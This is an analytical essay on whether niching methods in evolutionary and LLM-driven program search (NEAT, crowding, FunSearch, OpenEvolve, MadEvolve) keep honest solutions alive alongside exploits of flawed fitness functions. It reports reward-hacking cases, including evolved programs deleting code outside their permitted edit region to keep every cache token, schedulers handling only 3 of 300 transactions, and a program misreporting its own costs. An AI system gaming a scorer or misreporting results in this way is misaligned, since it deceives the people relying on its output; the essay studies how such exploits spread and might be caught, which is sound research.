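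The usual fix exaggerates differences in score by replacing each fitness f with α^f, for some base α. An offspring that scores one point more than its parent then wins with probability α/(α + 1). If each mutation flips a single bit, upward and downward moves balance when a fraction α/(α + 1) of the string's bits are correct. In a 100-bit string, that is about 67 correct bits for a base of 2 and 91 for a base of 10. The base has to grow in proportion to the length of the string for the search to reach the top. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt proved that a base somewhat above e × n, where n is the number of bits, gives the same success probability as deterministic crowding. For 100 bits, e × n is about 272.

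A base large enough for climbing one point at a time also makes it practically impossible for a lineage to return from the exploit to the honest solution. If the exploit scores four points more than the honest solution, an honest offspring beats an exploiting parent about once in 5.5 billion contests.

Generalised crowding multiplies the lower of the two fitnesses by a factor φ (phi) before the draw. Setting φ to 0 gives deterministic crowding, setting it to 1 gives probabilistic crowding, and values in between give intermediate behaviour. The proven guarantee on TwoMax requires φ to be somewhat below 1/(e²n), which is about 0.0014 for 100 bits. With φ at 0.001, an honest offspring of fitness 1 beats an exploiting parent of fitness 5 about once in 5,000 contests. That is still too rare to keep a useful number of lineages honest if exploits are as easy to find as in the 40-lineage example.

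### Restricted tournament selection

Restricted tournament selection, which Georges Harik introduced in 1995, uses a random sample, as De Jong's method does, but makes the offspring compete for a place in the population. The algorithm draws w members of the population, where w is the window size, finds the one closest to the offspring, and replaces it with the offspring if the offspring scores at least as well.

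With a large window, the sample nearly always includes the offspring's parent or another close relative, so the method behaves like deterministic crowding. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt proved that it succeeds on TwoMax with similar probability when the population is small and the window is at least 2.5μ ln n. For a population of 32 strings of 100 bits, that means 369 draws, with repeats allowed, though 8 were enough in their experiments.

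With a small window, all the draws may come from outside the offspring's niche. For a fixed window size w of three or more, the chance of finding both optima within n^(n−1) steps is provably at most of order μ^(w−1)/n, where μ is the population size and n is the string length. With a window of 3, the method therefore fails on long strings unless the population grows at least as fast as √n.

When the exploit scores higher, these errors all disadvantage the honest group. If half the population is honest and the window is 3, an offspring from either group has a one in eight chance of facing an opponent from the other, and the exploiting individual wins. A window of 8 cuts that chance to one in 256.

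Sampling w members without repeats protects the last honest solutions. Once fewer than w honest solutions remain, every sample contains at least one exploit, so an exploiting offspring competes with that exploit as long as the distance measure places it closer than the honest solutions in the sample. With w = 8, the last seven honest solutions are safe from exploits elsewhere, but their own exploiting offspring can still replace them.

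Covantes Osuna and Sudholt found that this protection can severely slow improvement. Suppose one honest solution remains among 99 exploits and produces a better honest offspring. The offspring scores below every exploit, so it can enter the population only by replacing its parent, which must be in the sample. With a window of 2, the honest solution is both the chosen parent and part of the sample in one step out of 5,000. Under the mutation-only version of deterministic crowding, it gets a chance to improve in one step out of 100. In their TwoMax experiments with a window of 2, the success rate dropped sharply for populations of 16 and 32, but recovered when they gave the runs more time.

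## Speciation in NEAT protects new structures

NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) is an evolutionary algorithm that sorts neural networks into species and makes the members of each species share their fitness. A neural network passes numbers from input nodes to output nodes along weighted connections, sometimes through hidden nodes. Earlier methods usually fixed the wiring and evolved only the weights. *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced NEAT, which evolves both. NEAT's networks start with no hidden nodes, and mutations gradually add connections and nodes.

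### Measuring the distance between two networks

NEAT treats each connection as a gene. When a mutation creates a new connection, the program gives it the next number from a global counter, and offspring inherit that number unchanged. Stanley and Miikkulainen call these numbers historical markings. Two genes with the same number come from the same original mutation, so the program can match the genes of two networks without analysing their wiring.

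Genes that appear in both networks are matching genes. A gene that appears in only one network is disjoint if its number falls within the range of the other network's numbers, and excess if it falls beyond that range. The genetic distance is:

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

E and D are the numbers of excess and disjoint genes, and W is the mean weight difference between matching genes. N is the number of genes in the larger network, but users can set it to 1 if both networks have fewer than 20 genes. Stanley and Miikkulainen set c₁ and c₂ to 1, c₃ to 0.4 and the threshold for sharing a species to 3 in most of their experiments.

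For example, one network has genes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, and another has genes 1 to 7, 9 and 10. They share five genes. Genes 6, 7 and 8 are disjoint, and 9 and 10 are excess. If the matching weights differ by 0.5 on average and N is 1, the distance is 2 + 3 + 0.2 = 5.2, so the two networks belong to different species.

Green (2009), in *Speciation in Canonical NEAT*, points out that dividing by N in larger networks limits the two wiring terms to a total of 1, while the weight term has no limit. Even if unmatched genes in both networks were counted, the wiring terms could reach only 2, which is below the threshold of 3, so differences in wiring alone would never separate two networks. Green notes that the original NEAT program leaves out the division, and the examples below do too.

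### Assigning species and dividing the offspring

Each species has a representative, which NEAT picks at random from the species' members in the previous generation. NEAT puts each new network into the first species on its list whose representative is close enough. If none is, NEAT creates a new species for it.

An honest network that is within the threshold of both an exploiting and an honest representative therefore joins whichever species comes first in the list, even if the other species' representative is closer. The NEAT-Python library avoids this by choosing the species with the closest representative.

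NEAT then divides each network's fitness by the size of its species. This is fitness sharing with a sharing function that equals 1 inside the species and 0 outside it. If a species has four members with fitnesses of 2, 4, 6 and 8, their shared fitnesses are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which add up to 5, the mean of the original four. The total for any species equals its mean fitness in the same way, and NEAT allots offspring in proportion to these totals:

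offspring of a species = population × its mean fitness / sum of all species' mean fitnesses

If a population of 150 consists of an honest species with a mean fitness of 1 and an exploiting species with a mean fitness of 5, the honest species gets 150 × 1/6 = 25 offspring and the exploiting species gets 125. As under ordinary fitness sharing, the current sizes of the species don't affect this split.

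The formula uses a species' mean score, so failed offspring reduce its share of the next generation. If half the exploiting networks lose the exploit through mutation and score 0, their species' mean falls to 2.5 and the honest species gets 43 offspring instead of 25. Exploits that break easily therefore take up less of the population than they would if offspring were allocated by best score.

Not all NEAT software follows this formula. NEAT-Python first rescales each species' mean so that the lowest fitness in the population becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In an example from its documentation, two species score 100 and 101. The original formula divides the offspring almost equally between them, but the library shrinks the weaker species to a preset minimum size. In the running example, an honest species that scores 1 would also shrink to the minimum if no network scored lower. If a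 failed network scored 0, the honest species would get its usual 25 offspring.

### One loophole can fill many species

The honest species gets 25 offspring only if all the exploiting networks are in one species. If the exploiters split into ten species, each with a mean fitness of 5, the means add up to 51 and the honest species gets 150/51, or about 3 offspring.

| Exploiting species | Honest offspring | Offspring in each exploiting species |
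|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 125 |
| 2 | 14 | 68 |
| 5 | 6 | 29 |
| 10 | 3 | 15 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 7 |

Under ordinary fitness sharing, several loopholes can shrink the honest group in this way. In NEAT, a single loophole is enough, because the distance measure compares networks' genes rather than their behavior, so ten species can use the same exploit through different wiring.

Historical markings can even separate networks with identical wiring. NEAT gives identical mutations the same number only if they occur in the same generation. If two lineages add the same two connections in different generations, each has two genes the other lacks, so the distance between them is at least 4, which is above the threshold.

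The larger group also has more chances to split into new species. In the smaller of Stanley and Miikkulainen's populations, an offspring has a 5 per cent chance of gaining a connection and a 3 per cent chance of gaining a node. With 125 exploiting and 25 honest offspring, there are about ten structural mutations per generation among the exploiters and two among the honest networks. Each new exploiting species leaves fewer offspring for the honest one. Honest networks gain offspring in the same way when they split.

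An honest species with only a few members is fragile because NEAT copies a species' best network unchanged into the next generation only if the species has more than five members. With six or more exploiting species, the honest species is too small to qualify. NEAT also has an 80 per cent chance of mutating each offspring's weights, so if the honest species gets three offspring, there is about a 51 per cent chance that all three have altered weights.

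One common adjustment can encourage the splitting. Stanley (2004), in *NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies (NEAT)*, describes adjusting the threshold to reach a target number of species, lowering it when there are too few and raising it when there are too many. If the target is ten and the population contains only two strategies, the program keeps lowering the threshold until small genetic differences produce ten species, most of which could be exploiting.

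### Why NEAT needs species

Stanley and Miikkulainen added species to NEAT because new structures usually score badly at first. A new connection starts with a random weight, which can disrupt a network that worked before. When NEAT adds a node, it splits an existing connection and gives the first half a weight of 1 and the second half the old weight, so the network's behaviour changes only slightly. Even so, a larger network usually needs several generations of weight changes before its new parts are useful, and smaller networks improve faster in the meantime.

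To test the value of species, Stanley and Miikkulainen removed them from NEAT and had the networks balance two poles of different lengths on a moving cart. A run succeeded when a network kept both poles up for 100,000 time steps, or about 30 simulated minutes. They argued that without species, new structures could not survive if the networks started out minimal, so they started this version with random wiring. They also tested a version that kept species but started with random wiring.

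| Version | Starting networks | Mean networks scored before success | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | No hidden nodes | 3,600 | 0 of 120 |
| Species, random start | 1 to 10 hidden nodes | 23,033 | 1 of 20 |
| No species, random start | Random wiring | 25,600 | 5 of 20 |

The version without species took about seven times as long as full NEAT on average, not counting its failed runs. However, it also had a random start, and most of the slowdown also appears in the version that had a random start but kept species. The means of these two versions differ by only 11 per cent. The gap in failures is larger, with the six failures in their 40 runs split five to one, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18 per cent of the time.

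The experiment therefore gives weak evidence that species help a population that already has varied wiring. The stronger case for species is that they let NEAT start with small networks, which the results suggest is a large advantage. But that case relies partly on the argument that new structures would die out without species, since the table doesn't include a version of NEAT that starts small without them.

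Stanley and Miikkulainen observed that without speciation, a population with varied wiring converged within ten generations on whichever wiring scored best at the start. If that wiring suited an exploit, the structures needed for an honest solution could disappear before their weights had time to improve.

### Shelter for half-built solutions

Like ordinary fitness sharing, NEAT's speciation protects half-built exploits as well as half-built honest solutions. If a half-built exploit with a fitness of 0.5 starts its own species, and the only other species is an honest one with a mean fitness of 1, the exploit's species gets 50 of the 150 offspring.

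The rule still gives a half-built honest solution with the same fitness fewer offspring when it has to compete with finished exploits. It gets about 14 offspring against one exploiting species with a mean fitness of 5, and 1.5 against ten such species.

Speciation also doesn't protect a new structure right away. A new connection adds 1 to a network's distance from its parent, and a new node adds 2, because splitting a connection creates two genes. With a threshold of 3, a single mutation usually leaves the new network in its parent's species, where NEAT removes the lowest performers before breeding. A structure that performs badly at first can therefore be lost before it founds a species. Stanley and Miikkulainen describe a typical pole-balancing run in which the initial species was the only one until the fifth generation.

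Some exploits need less structure than the honest solution. In a harder version of the pole task, the network does not receive the velocities of the cart and poles. An honest controller has to work them out, which requires recurrent connections, which feed a network's earlier activity back into it. A network can avoid this by jerking the cart back and forth quickly enough to keep the poles wiggling in the air. Stanley and Miikkulainen used a fitness function that Frédéric Gruau and colleagues had designed to penalise this trick.

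If the fitness function had rewarded only how long the poles stayed up, NEAT might well have found the wiggling exploit first, since it starts with simple networks. The honest controller would then have been the new structure that needed protection. If an exploit required more wiring than the honest solution, the exploit would be the one that needed protection.

### When a species stops improving

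NEAT's protection has a time limit. If the best fitness in a species doesn't improve for 15 generations, NEAT no longer lets the species reproduce. This frees places for other species, but it can also end an honest lineage that has stopped improving because it already does the task as well as possible.

For example, suppose an honest species reaches its maximum fitness of 1 in generation 30. An exploiting species has a fitness of 2 then and gains 0.1 every five generations. By generation 45, the exploiting species has reached 2.3, and the honest species still gets about 45 of the 150 offspring. But the honest species has gone 15 generations without improving, so NEAT stops it from breeding. The exploiting species keeps breeding because its best score is still rising.

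Stanley and Miikkulainen don't say whether NEAT still copies the best network of a species that isn't allowed to breed. If it does, the honest species has one member in the next generation. That is too few to qualify for another copy, so the species disappears one generation later.

An honest lineage can outlast its species by founding a new one, which has its own 15 generations to improve. At the mutation rates above, a lineage gains about 0.11 genes per generation. Ignoring selection and crossover, two lineages that separated 15 generations ago would differ by about 3.3 genes on average, slightly more than the threshold. It is therefore plausible, but far from certain, that an honest lineage would survive this way. Its networks would also have to keep growing just to stay in the population.

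Applied literally, the 15-generation rule also removes an exploit that reaches its maximum score early. An exploit is more likely to survive if scores have no upper limit, because its score can keep improving.

Under a second rule, NEAT lets only the best two species reproduce in the rare case that the whole population's fitness doesn't improve for more than 20 generations. If there is one honest species and one exploiting species, both can stay. If the exploiters have split into two or more species that outscore the honest one, the honest species can't reproduce.

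The typical pole-balancing run ended in generation 29, when the winning species had 38 of the 150 networks and most of the species that had fallen behind around generation 21 were still present. This is evidence that a better species doesn't immediately take over, but about eight generations is too short for the 15-generation limit to remove a species that stopped improving when it fell behind.

### Exploits inside an honest species

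Two networks with the same wiring can share a species even if one exploits and the other is honest. Suppose they have the same ten connections and differ only in one weight, by 2. The mean weight difference is 0.2, so their distance is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Under the usual settings, networks with identical wiring belong to different species only if their weights differ by more than 7.5 on average.

Stanley and Miikkulainen used a population of 1,000 and stricter settings for the harder pole task. They raised c₃ to 3 and the threshold to 4, so networks with the same wiring were placed in different species if their mean weight difference exceeded 1.33. The two networks in this example would have a distance of only 0.6 under these settings.

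Once an exploit appears inside an honest species, the honest members have no protection from it. The exploiter scores higher and produces more offspring, while NEAT removes the lowest performers. Crossover can speed up the takeover when the exploit needs extra connections, because offspring always inherit unmatched genes from the fitter parent. Weight mutations are much more common than structural ones, so an exploit that needs only new weights will probably start in an honest species.

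Other honest species are better protected, because an exploit seldom spreads between species by crossover. With an interspecies mating rate of 0.001, a population of 150 would have roughly one such mating every nine generations. As with lineages under deterministic crowding, each species usually has to find the exploit for itself. But in NEAT, when one species finds it, the others also get fewer offspring. If ten honest species each have a mean fitness of 1 and one of them becomes an exploiting species with a mean of 5, the other nine together drop from 135 offspring to 96.

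### Exploits found by NEAT and related methods

Robots evolved with rtNEAT, a real-time version of NEAT, exploited a bug in the video game NERO, in which players train teams of robots. *Real-Time Neuroevolution in the NERO Video Game* (Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen, 2005) introduced rtNEAT. Players could put up walls to teach their robots to go around obstacles. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls instead. The developers had to fix the bug in the game engine that made this possible.

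Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014) found more exploits while testing four evolutionary methods on 61 Atari games in *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*. One of the methods, HyperNEAT, uses NEAT to evolve a small network that sets the weights of a larger one. In Krull, HyperNEAT found a repeatable sequence that earned an extra life each time, so the player could keep scoring until the experiment's limit of 50,000 frames. Hausknecht and colleagues thought this was probably a flaw in the game's design. In Beam Rider, HyperNEAT learned to move the joystick quickly from side to side to keep the ship between lanes, where enemies could not hit it.

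These cases show that NEAT's species don't prevent exploits, but not that species make exploits more likely. On Krull, the highest-scoring evolutionary method was CMA-ES, which draws candidates from a single probability distribution and has no species. We can't tell from the score alone whether CMA-ES used the same loop.

None of these accounts reports how many honest networks remained in the population or which species they belonged to. The predictions here about how exploiting and honest networks divide the population follow from NEAT's rules, and these experiments did not test them. A direct test must label each network as exploiting or honest in every generation and record its species.

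## Whether niches separate exploits from honest solutions

A niche protects an honest lineage from an exploit only if the distance measure puts the two in different niches. In NEAT, for example, an exploiting network and an honest one can share a species if they have the same wiring and similar weights. The table shows how this condition applies to each niching method, including grid archives, which many systems that evolve computer programs now use. A grid archive sorts solutions into cells by features such as length and keeps only the best solution in each cell.

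| Method | What has to separate the exploit from the honest solution |
|---|---|
| Fitness sharing | Enough distance to bring the sharing function below the honest fitness divided by the exploit's fitness |
| Deterministic crowding | A match between the exploiting offspring and an exploiting parent, not an honest one |
| NEAT | A genetic distance that puts them in different species |
| Grid archive | Features that put them in different cells |

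Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the honest lineage survives. Its niche can still be too small to last, for example.

Separating exploits from honest solutions is hardest when an exploit first appears. The first exploit is usually the offspring of an honest solution and differs from it only in the change that opened the loophole. If the distance measure treats that change as small, the exploit starts inside the honest niche. The same problem occurs under crowding when an exploit differs from an honest solution by one gene.

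A distance measure can also err the other way, by putting copies of one exploit in different niches. Each niche then gets its own share of the population, as happens in NEAT when one loophole fills many species.

Two real programs show how much depends on the choice of measure. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that save memory when a language model reads a long prompt. The model stores data about every token (a word or part of a word) in a cache, and each program decides which tokens to keep. At 88 per cent compression, an honest program keeps the most useful 12 per cent. It rearranges the tokens so that the k best come last, then selects them with the code `[-k:]`. Some evolved programs had lost that code and returned every token, so the language model did as well as it would with a full cache.

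### Distance in genes or code

The exploit and the honest program differ by five characters, so a measure based on their text treats them as nearly identical. *RankEvolve* (2026), a system that evolves programs for finding documents, sorts programs by two such measures, length and edit distance from the rest of the population. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another.

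Suppose a grid groups programs by length in bins 200 characters wide. An exploit made by deleting five characters from an honest program lands in a different bin only if the honest program's length is within five characters of its bin's lower edge, which is true of one program in 40. Otherwise the exploit competes with its honest parent for the same bin and wins.

Code distance can also separate programs that behave identically. A language model can rename every variable in a program and reorder its functions without changing what the program does. Two copies of the same exploit can therefore be hundreds of edits apart and occupy separate cells.

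Comparing code works better when the exploit needs a different design from the honest solution. Bird and Layzell's search for an oscillator produced a radio receiver instead, and its wiring was probably quite different from a real oscillator's. A measure that compared wiring might have separated the two designs, though not necessarily when one first evolved into the other.

### Distance in behaviour

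A behavioural measure compares what solutions do. Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017) point out in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* that the right measure depends on the task. It could be the final position of a robot in a maze, or the position of a walking robot's centre of mass.

An obvious measure for the cache programs is the share of tokens that a program keeps, which is 12 per cent for the honest program and 100 per cent for the exploit. The exploit would then leave the honest niche as soon as it lost the five characters.

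A behavioural measure can't separate an exploit from an honest solution if it leaves out whatever the exploit does differently. A NERO robot that wiggles up a wall and one that goes around it can finish in the same place, so a measure based on final position would put them in the same niche. Measuring the greatest height each robot reached would separate them, but a designer who didn't suspect that robots could climb walls would have little reason to record height.

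A designer who does know what to measure may not need a niche. If honest programs keep 12 per cent of the tokens, the fitness function can reject any program that keeps more. Poudel and colleagues added a check like this after they found the exploit. Behavioural niches are more useful against loopholes that nobody has foreseen. To catch those, a designer could record general features such as running time, memory use and output size, and hope that an exploit is unusual in at least one of them.

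But each extra feature makes the grid larger. Five features with ten bins each give 100,000 cells. In a search that produces a few thousand programs, most cells would stay empty and few programs would compete, so the grid would have little effect on which programs survive.

### Distance in test scores

The designer can also compare solutions by their scores on each test, as implicit sharing does indirectly. These scores are usually available already, so they don't have to choose a new feature.

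Poudel and colleagues tested their programs on RULER, a benchmark with 13 tasks that require a language model to use information from a long text. Test scores would clearly separate the exploit from their best honest program. The exploit keeps the full cache, so its scores match those of an uncompressed model, which scored almost 100 on both tracking variables and finding common words. At 88 per cent compression, the honest program scored 58 on the first task and 46 on the second.

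At 25 per cent compression, niches based on test scores would barely separate the exploit from the honest program, because the honest program scored within 1.3 points of the uncompressed model on every group of tasks. The better an honest solution does the task, the more its scores resemble those of an exploit that gets full marks. Such a niche can therefore protect a mediocre honest solution but stop protecting it as it improves.

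Some systems also use the total score as a feature. *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) describes a system that evolves programs for cosmology and sorts them by length, code similarity and total score. If an honest program scores 1, an exploit scores 5 and the score bins are one point wide, the exploit can't take the honest program's cell, even if their code is almost identical. But if they score 91 and 96 on a 100-point scale with ten bins, they can share a cell, and the exploit then replaces the honest program because it scores higher.

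### Islands and archives in program search

Current program-search systems use a large language model to produce new candidates. They put one or more existing programs in a prompt, ask the model to improve them, then run and score the result. Most use islands, archives or both to keep the population varied.

An island is a subpopulation that evolves separately and exchanges programs with other islands only occasionally. A new program normally joins its parent's island, so islands separate programs by ancestry and need no distance measure. This can protect an honest program from a nearly identical exploit on another island, but not from an exploit on the same island.

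FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs for mathematical problems, divides its programs into islands. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) explain that each island starts with a copy of the same program. The system picks an island at random, puts two programs from that island in a prompt and stores the resulting programs on the same island.

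Within each island, FunSearch groups programs with identical scores on every test input into a cluster. It then picks a cluster with probability proportional to e^(s/T), where s is the cluster's score and T is a temperature that controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. As under fitness sharing, the number of programs in a cluster doesn't affect its chance of selection. An honest program alone in its cluster is therefore no less likely to be selected when exploits multiply within another cluster.

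However, the exponential formula strongly favours the higher score. If an honest cluster scores 1, an exploiting cluster scores 5 and T is 1, FunSearch picks the honest cluster 1.8 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent under fitness sharing. FunSearch lowers T as an island fills up, and at a T of 0.5 the honest cluster's chance falls to 0.03 per cent. It resets T to its starting value each time the island gains a set number of programs.

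Google DeepMind's later system, AlphaEvolve, also draws on islands and on MAP-Elites, the best-known kind of grid archive. AlphaEvolve's exact rules are unclear. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's developers mention both ideas only briefly. Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, however, attribute specific settings to it, including five islands of up to 25 programs.

*ThetaEvolve* describes in more detail how OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, combines the two ideas. Each new program normally stays on its parent's island, which has its own grid based on features such as code length and diversity. If the new program's cell is already occupied, the higher-scoring program gets the cell. OpenEvolve also keeps a list of the best programs from all islands and draws some parents from it.

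Fitness sharing, a classic niching method, limits how much of the population an exploit can occupy, but a grid does not limit how many cells it can take. Suppose an island has a grid of 100 cells and each new exploit replaces the program in a random cell. An honest program in a given cell has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 exploits and a 1 per cent chance of surviving 460. Honest programs can return to those cells only if they outscore the exploits.

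### How an exploit spreads between islands

FunSearch exchanges programs between islands when it replaces the weaker ones. Every four hours, it ranks the islands by the score of their best program and empties the lower half. It then restarts each empty island with a copy of the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues designed this to stop the search from spending time on islands that are stuck.

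Suppose one of ten islands produces an exploit that outscores every honest program. At the next reset, that island survives along with four honest ones. Each of the five empty islands has a one in five chance of receiving the exploit, so on average one does. The expected number of exploiting islands doubles at each reset until they make up half the total. The following reset then removes the last honest islands, because all the survivors are exploiting ones.

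Under these assumptions, the exploit takes over all ten islands after four resets on average, or 16 hours. It has a 92 per cent chance of doing so within 20 hours. The calculation leaves out cases where the exploit arises independently on other islands, which would speed up the takeover. It also assumes that no honest program overtakes the exploit.

If a half-built exploit is the best program on an island that ranks in the lower half, FunSearch's next reset deletes it. Fitness sharing would instead protect the exploit if it was far enough from the honest solutions. But FunSearch also deletes an island whose honest programs are improving slowly, even if they would eventually have done better than the rest.

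Other systems copy good programs to neighbouring islands. By default, MadEvolve arranges five islands in a ring, and each sends the best tenth of its programs to its neighbour every five generations. An exploit that stays among the best programs can reach all five islands after four migrations, or 20 generations. The four main MadEvolve runs lasted between 233 and 1,165 generations, so the ring would have kept such an exploit off some islands for only a small part of each run.

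An exploit can also spread between islands through the prompts. MadEvolve's prompts include the best program found on any island as an example for the language model. If that program contains an exploit, the model can copy it into an honest program on another island before the next migration. In FunSearch, both programs in a prompt come from the same island, so an exploit can't spread between islands this way.

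*AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes a system that makes migration optional. Each island has a language-model agent that sees the scores and descriptions of programs from neighbouring islands and decides whether to use them. An agent that recognised an exploit could ignore it, but the system offers each agent the highest-scoring programs from neighbouring islands, so a successful exploit would probably be among them.

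### The cache-eviction runs

Poudel and colleagues ran OpenEvolve four times with more islands and larger populations than in their earlier runs, to test whether more variety would help it find a better kind of program. Each run lasted 500 iterations and used the same language model. In two of the four runs, the best program was the exploit that kept every token. Both programs scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for a model with no compression.

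| Run | Islands | Population | Temperature | Exploit's score | Honest or corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 400 | 0.7 | none | 28.9 |
| 2 | 9 | 400 | 1.0 | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 400 | 1.2 | none | 20.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 600 | 0.9 | 95.6 | 27.0 |

Temperature controls how random the language model's output is. Poudel and colleagues got the corrected scores by restoring the missing `[-k:]` in the two exploits and testing them again. The corrected programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, below the 84.6 of the best honest program from the team's other work.

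The low corrected scores may partly result from the exploit. A program that keeps every token gets the same result however it ranks them. Once a program has the exploit, selection no longer favors good ranking in its descendants, and mutations can damage the ranking code without lowering their fitness.

The runs can't show whether the number of islands made exploits more likely. Run 4 had more islands than the others, but it also had a larger population, a different temperature and more frequent migration. Runs 1 to 3 differed only in temperature, yet an exploit ranked first in only one of them. An earlier run with three islands had no reported exploit, but it was a single run with other settings changed. All four runs in the table used the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.

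Poudel and colleagues also started three longer runs of 1,500 iterations with 12 islands, but two stalled before saving any results. In the run that finished, the best program at iteration 1,073 was honest and scored 90.7 at 83 per cent compression, within about half a point of their best honest program. By iteration 1,264, an exploit scoring 95.6 had displaced it. This exploit had also lost the `[-k:]`, and it came from a different lineage on another island.

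The missing code was in a part of the program that the language model was not supposed to change. Markers in the file showed where the model could make edits, but OpenEvolve didn't enforce them. The archive sorted programs by length and by the similarity of their editable sections. Removing only the `[-k:]` shortened an honest program by five characters and left its editable section unchanged, so the exploit would nearly always have landed in its honest parent's cell and replaced the parent.

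Poudel and colleagues write that the search did not retain the honest program from iteration 1,073. They don't say whether an exploit took its cell or how many honest programs remained on the 12 islands. The run therefore shows that an exploit can replace an honest program as the overall best despite islands and a grid archive, but it doesn't show whether honest lineages died out. Their account of the run also contradicts itself, because the rules listed in one appendix include a token-count check that the exploit could not have passed.

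Classic fitness sharing might have handled this case better. OpenEvolve's archive combined the scores from two rounds of tests, which gave the honest program 90.7 and the exploit 95.7. With scores that close, fitness sharing would keep about 49 per cent of the population honest if the niches didn't overlap. If the niches did overlap, the honest program would still survive as long as the two programs were more than about 5 per cent of a niche radius apart. In a shared grid cell, the exploit's five-point lead is enough to exclude the honest program.

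### A replay of 600 runs

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research went back over the logs of a much larger set of 600 runs to compare the cost of three search methods. Each method had 40 runs of 200 iterations on each of five tasks. The methods were OpenEvolve, which Oved and colleagues describe as using islands and an archive; EvoX, which evolves its own selection rule; and AdaEvolve, an adaptive method.

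In one task, programs had to schedule 300 database transactions for the highest throughput. The best program scored five times as high as the baseline of programs that the language model wrote without evolution. It had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the fitness function didn't check for the rest. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the best score fell from about 21,300 to about 4,400. The exploit scored nearly five times as high as the best honest solution, which is close to the 5-to-1 gap in the two-peak example.

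The top program was an exploit in 3 of the 120 runs on this task. In the worst of these runs, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of the run's candidates had that exploit's score. A code-based measure could have counted these programs as many different solutions and spread them over many niches.

In all three runs, the upper part of the archive contained only exploits. Oved and colleagues had no honest program to replace them with, so they left these runs out of the corrected comparison. Some honest programs may have survived lower in the archive, since the upper part holds only the best-scoring programs. OpenEvolve had a population of 40 in these experiments, so if the worst run was an OpenEvolve run, its 69 exploits would have been more than enough to fill every place.

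All 40 of EvoX's winning programs on this task scheduled every transaction, so the three exploits were in runs of OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve. The corrections lowered the results of both methods, so OpenEvolve had one or two of the three. This is too few to show that its islands and archive made any difference. If three exploits were spread at random over the three methods, at least one method would have none 77 per cent of the time.

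EvoX also produced exploits on other tasks. In one task, programs planned how to send data between cloud servers, and EvoX's top program misreported its own costs. In another, programs scheduled requests to a language model, and the best program in 22 of 120 runs answered as few as 2 per cent of the requests. Without an extra check, all three methods would have returned a program like this as their best result.

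The choice of language model may also matter. The main runs used GPT-5 mini. When Oved and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs they checked on the transaction task were honest, although three on the cloud task misreported their costs. The difference on the transaction task could easily be chance, because if both models were equally likely to produce the exploit, all three cases on that task would come from the same model about a quarter of the time.

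### When the islands converge

Islands can lose their variety even without an exploit. Li, Zang and Münchmeyer report that in several early MadEvolve runs, all the islands ended up with nearly identical programs, even though MadEvolve has islands, a grid and a separate list of the best programs. They fixed this by adjusting several settings, including how often and how many programs migrated, and they credit the islands and grid with preserving several strategies after that.

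Li, Zang and Münchmeyer also found an exploit in a task to reconstruct how matter was distributed in the early universe. The fitness function averaged accuracy equally over all distance scales, so evolved programs gave up accuracy at the large scales, which mattered most to the researchers, for small gains at small scales. The researchers fixed this by adding a penalty for poor accuracy at large scales. Islands that can converge on one program can also converge on an exploit, but the paper doesn't report whether the converged islands contained this one, so the convergence and the exploit may be unrelated.

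The evidence from all three projects concerns islands and archives. None of them tested fitness sharing, crowding or NEAT, so their results can't confirm or refute the predictions for those methods. They also didn't compare how many exploits the same search produces with and without niching.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) comes closer to this kind of test. It compares two forms of grid archive with a rule that admits a program whenever it beats the worst one in the population. It also compares islands connected in a ring, fully connected islands, and isolated islands. On the problem of packing 32 circles into a square, only the ring beat AlphaEvolve's result, and the fully connected islands had a slightly higher average score than the isolated ones. However, it compares these designs by score and does not count exploits, and a higher score could come from an exploit or an honest solution.

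A direct test would need many runs if exploits are as rare as they were on the transaction task, where they came top in 2.5 per cent of runs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that niching doubles a rate like this, researchers would need roughly 900 runs with niching and 900 without. Detecting that it halves the rate would take about 1,800 of each. The request-scheduling task would be more practical because exploits came top in 18 per cent of its runs, so about 90 runs of each kind would be enough to detect a doubling. These comparisons would show only how often an exploit wins. To measure coexistence, researchers would also have to label the programs on every island throughout each run.

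## Whether coexistence makes exploits easier to spot

Niching could also help people notice exploits. If honest solutions are still in the population, a reviewer (a person or a language model that examines the results) can compare them with the exploits and ask why they differ. This argument has four premises:

1. An honest lineage survives until the review.
2. The reviewer looks at more than the top-scoring solution.
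3. The exploit and the honest solution differ visibly on some input or measure.
4. The reviewer can tell which of the two does the intended task.

If only the last premise fails, the reviewer notices a difference but may still keep the exploit.

A reviewer can compare an exploit with a record of a dead honest solution just as well as with a living one. Poudel and colleagues could still report the score of an honest cache program after an exploit had displaced it. Niching matters more when honest lineages would otherwise die out early. Without it, the log would contain only crude honest programs, and a reviewer would expect any finished solution, honest or not, to look different from those.

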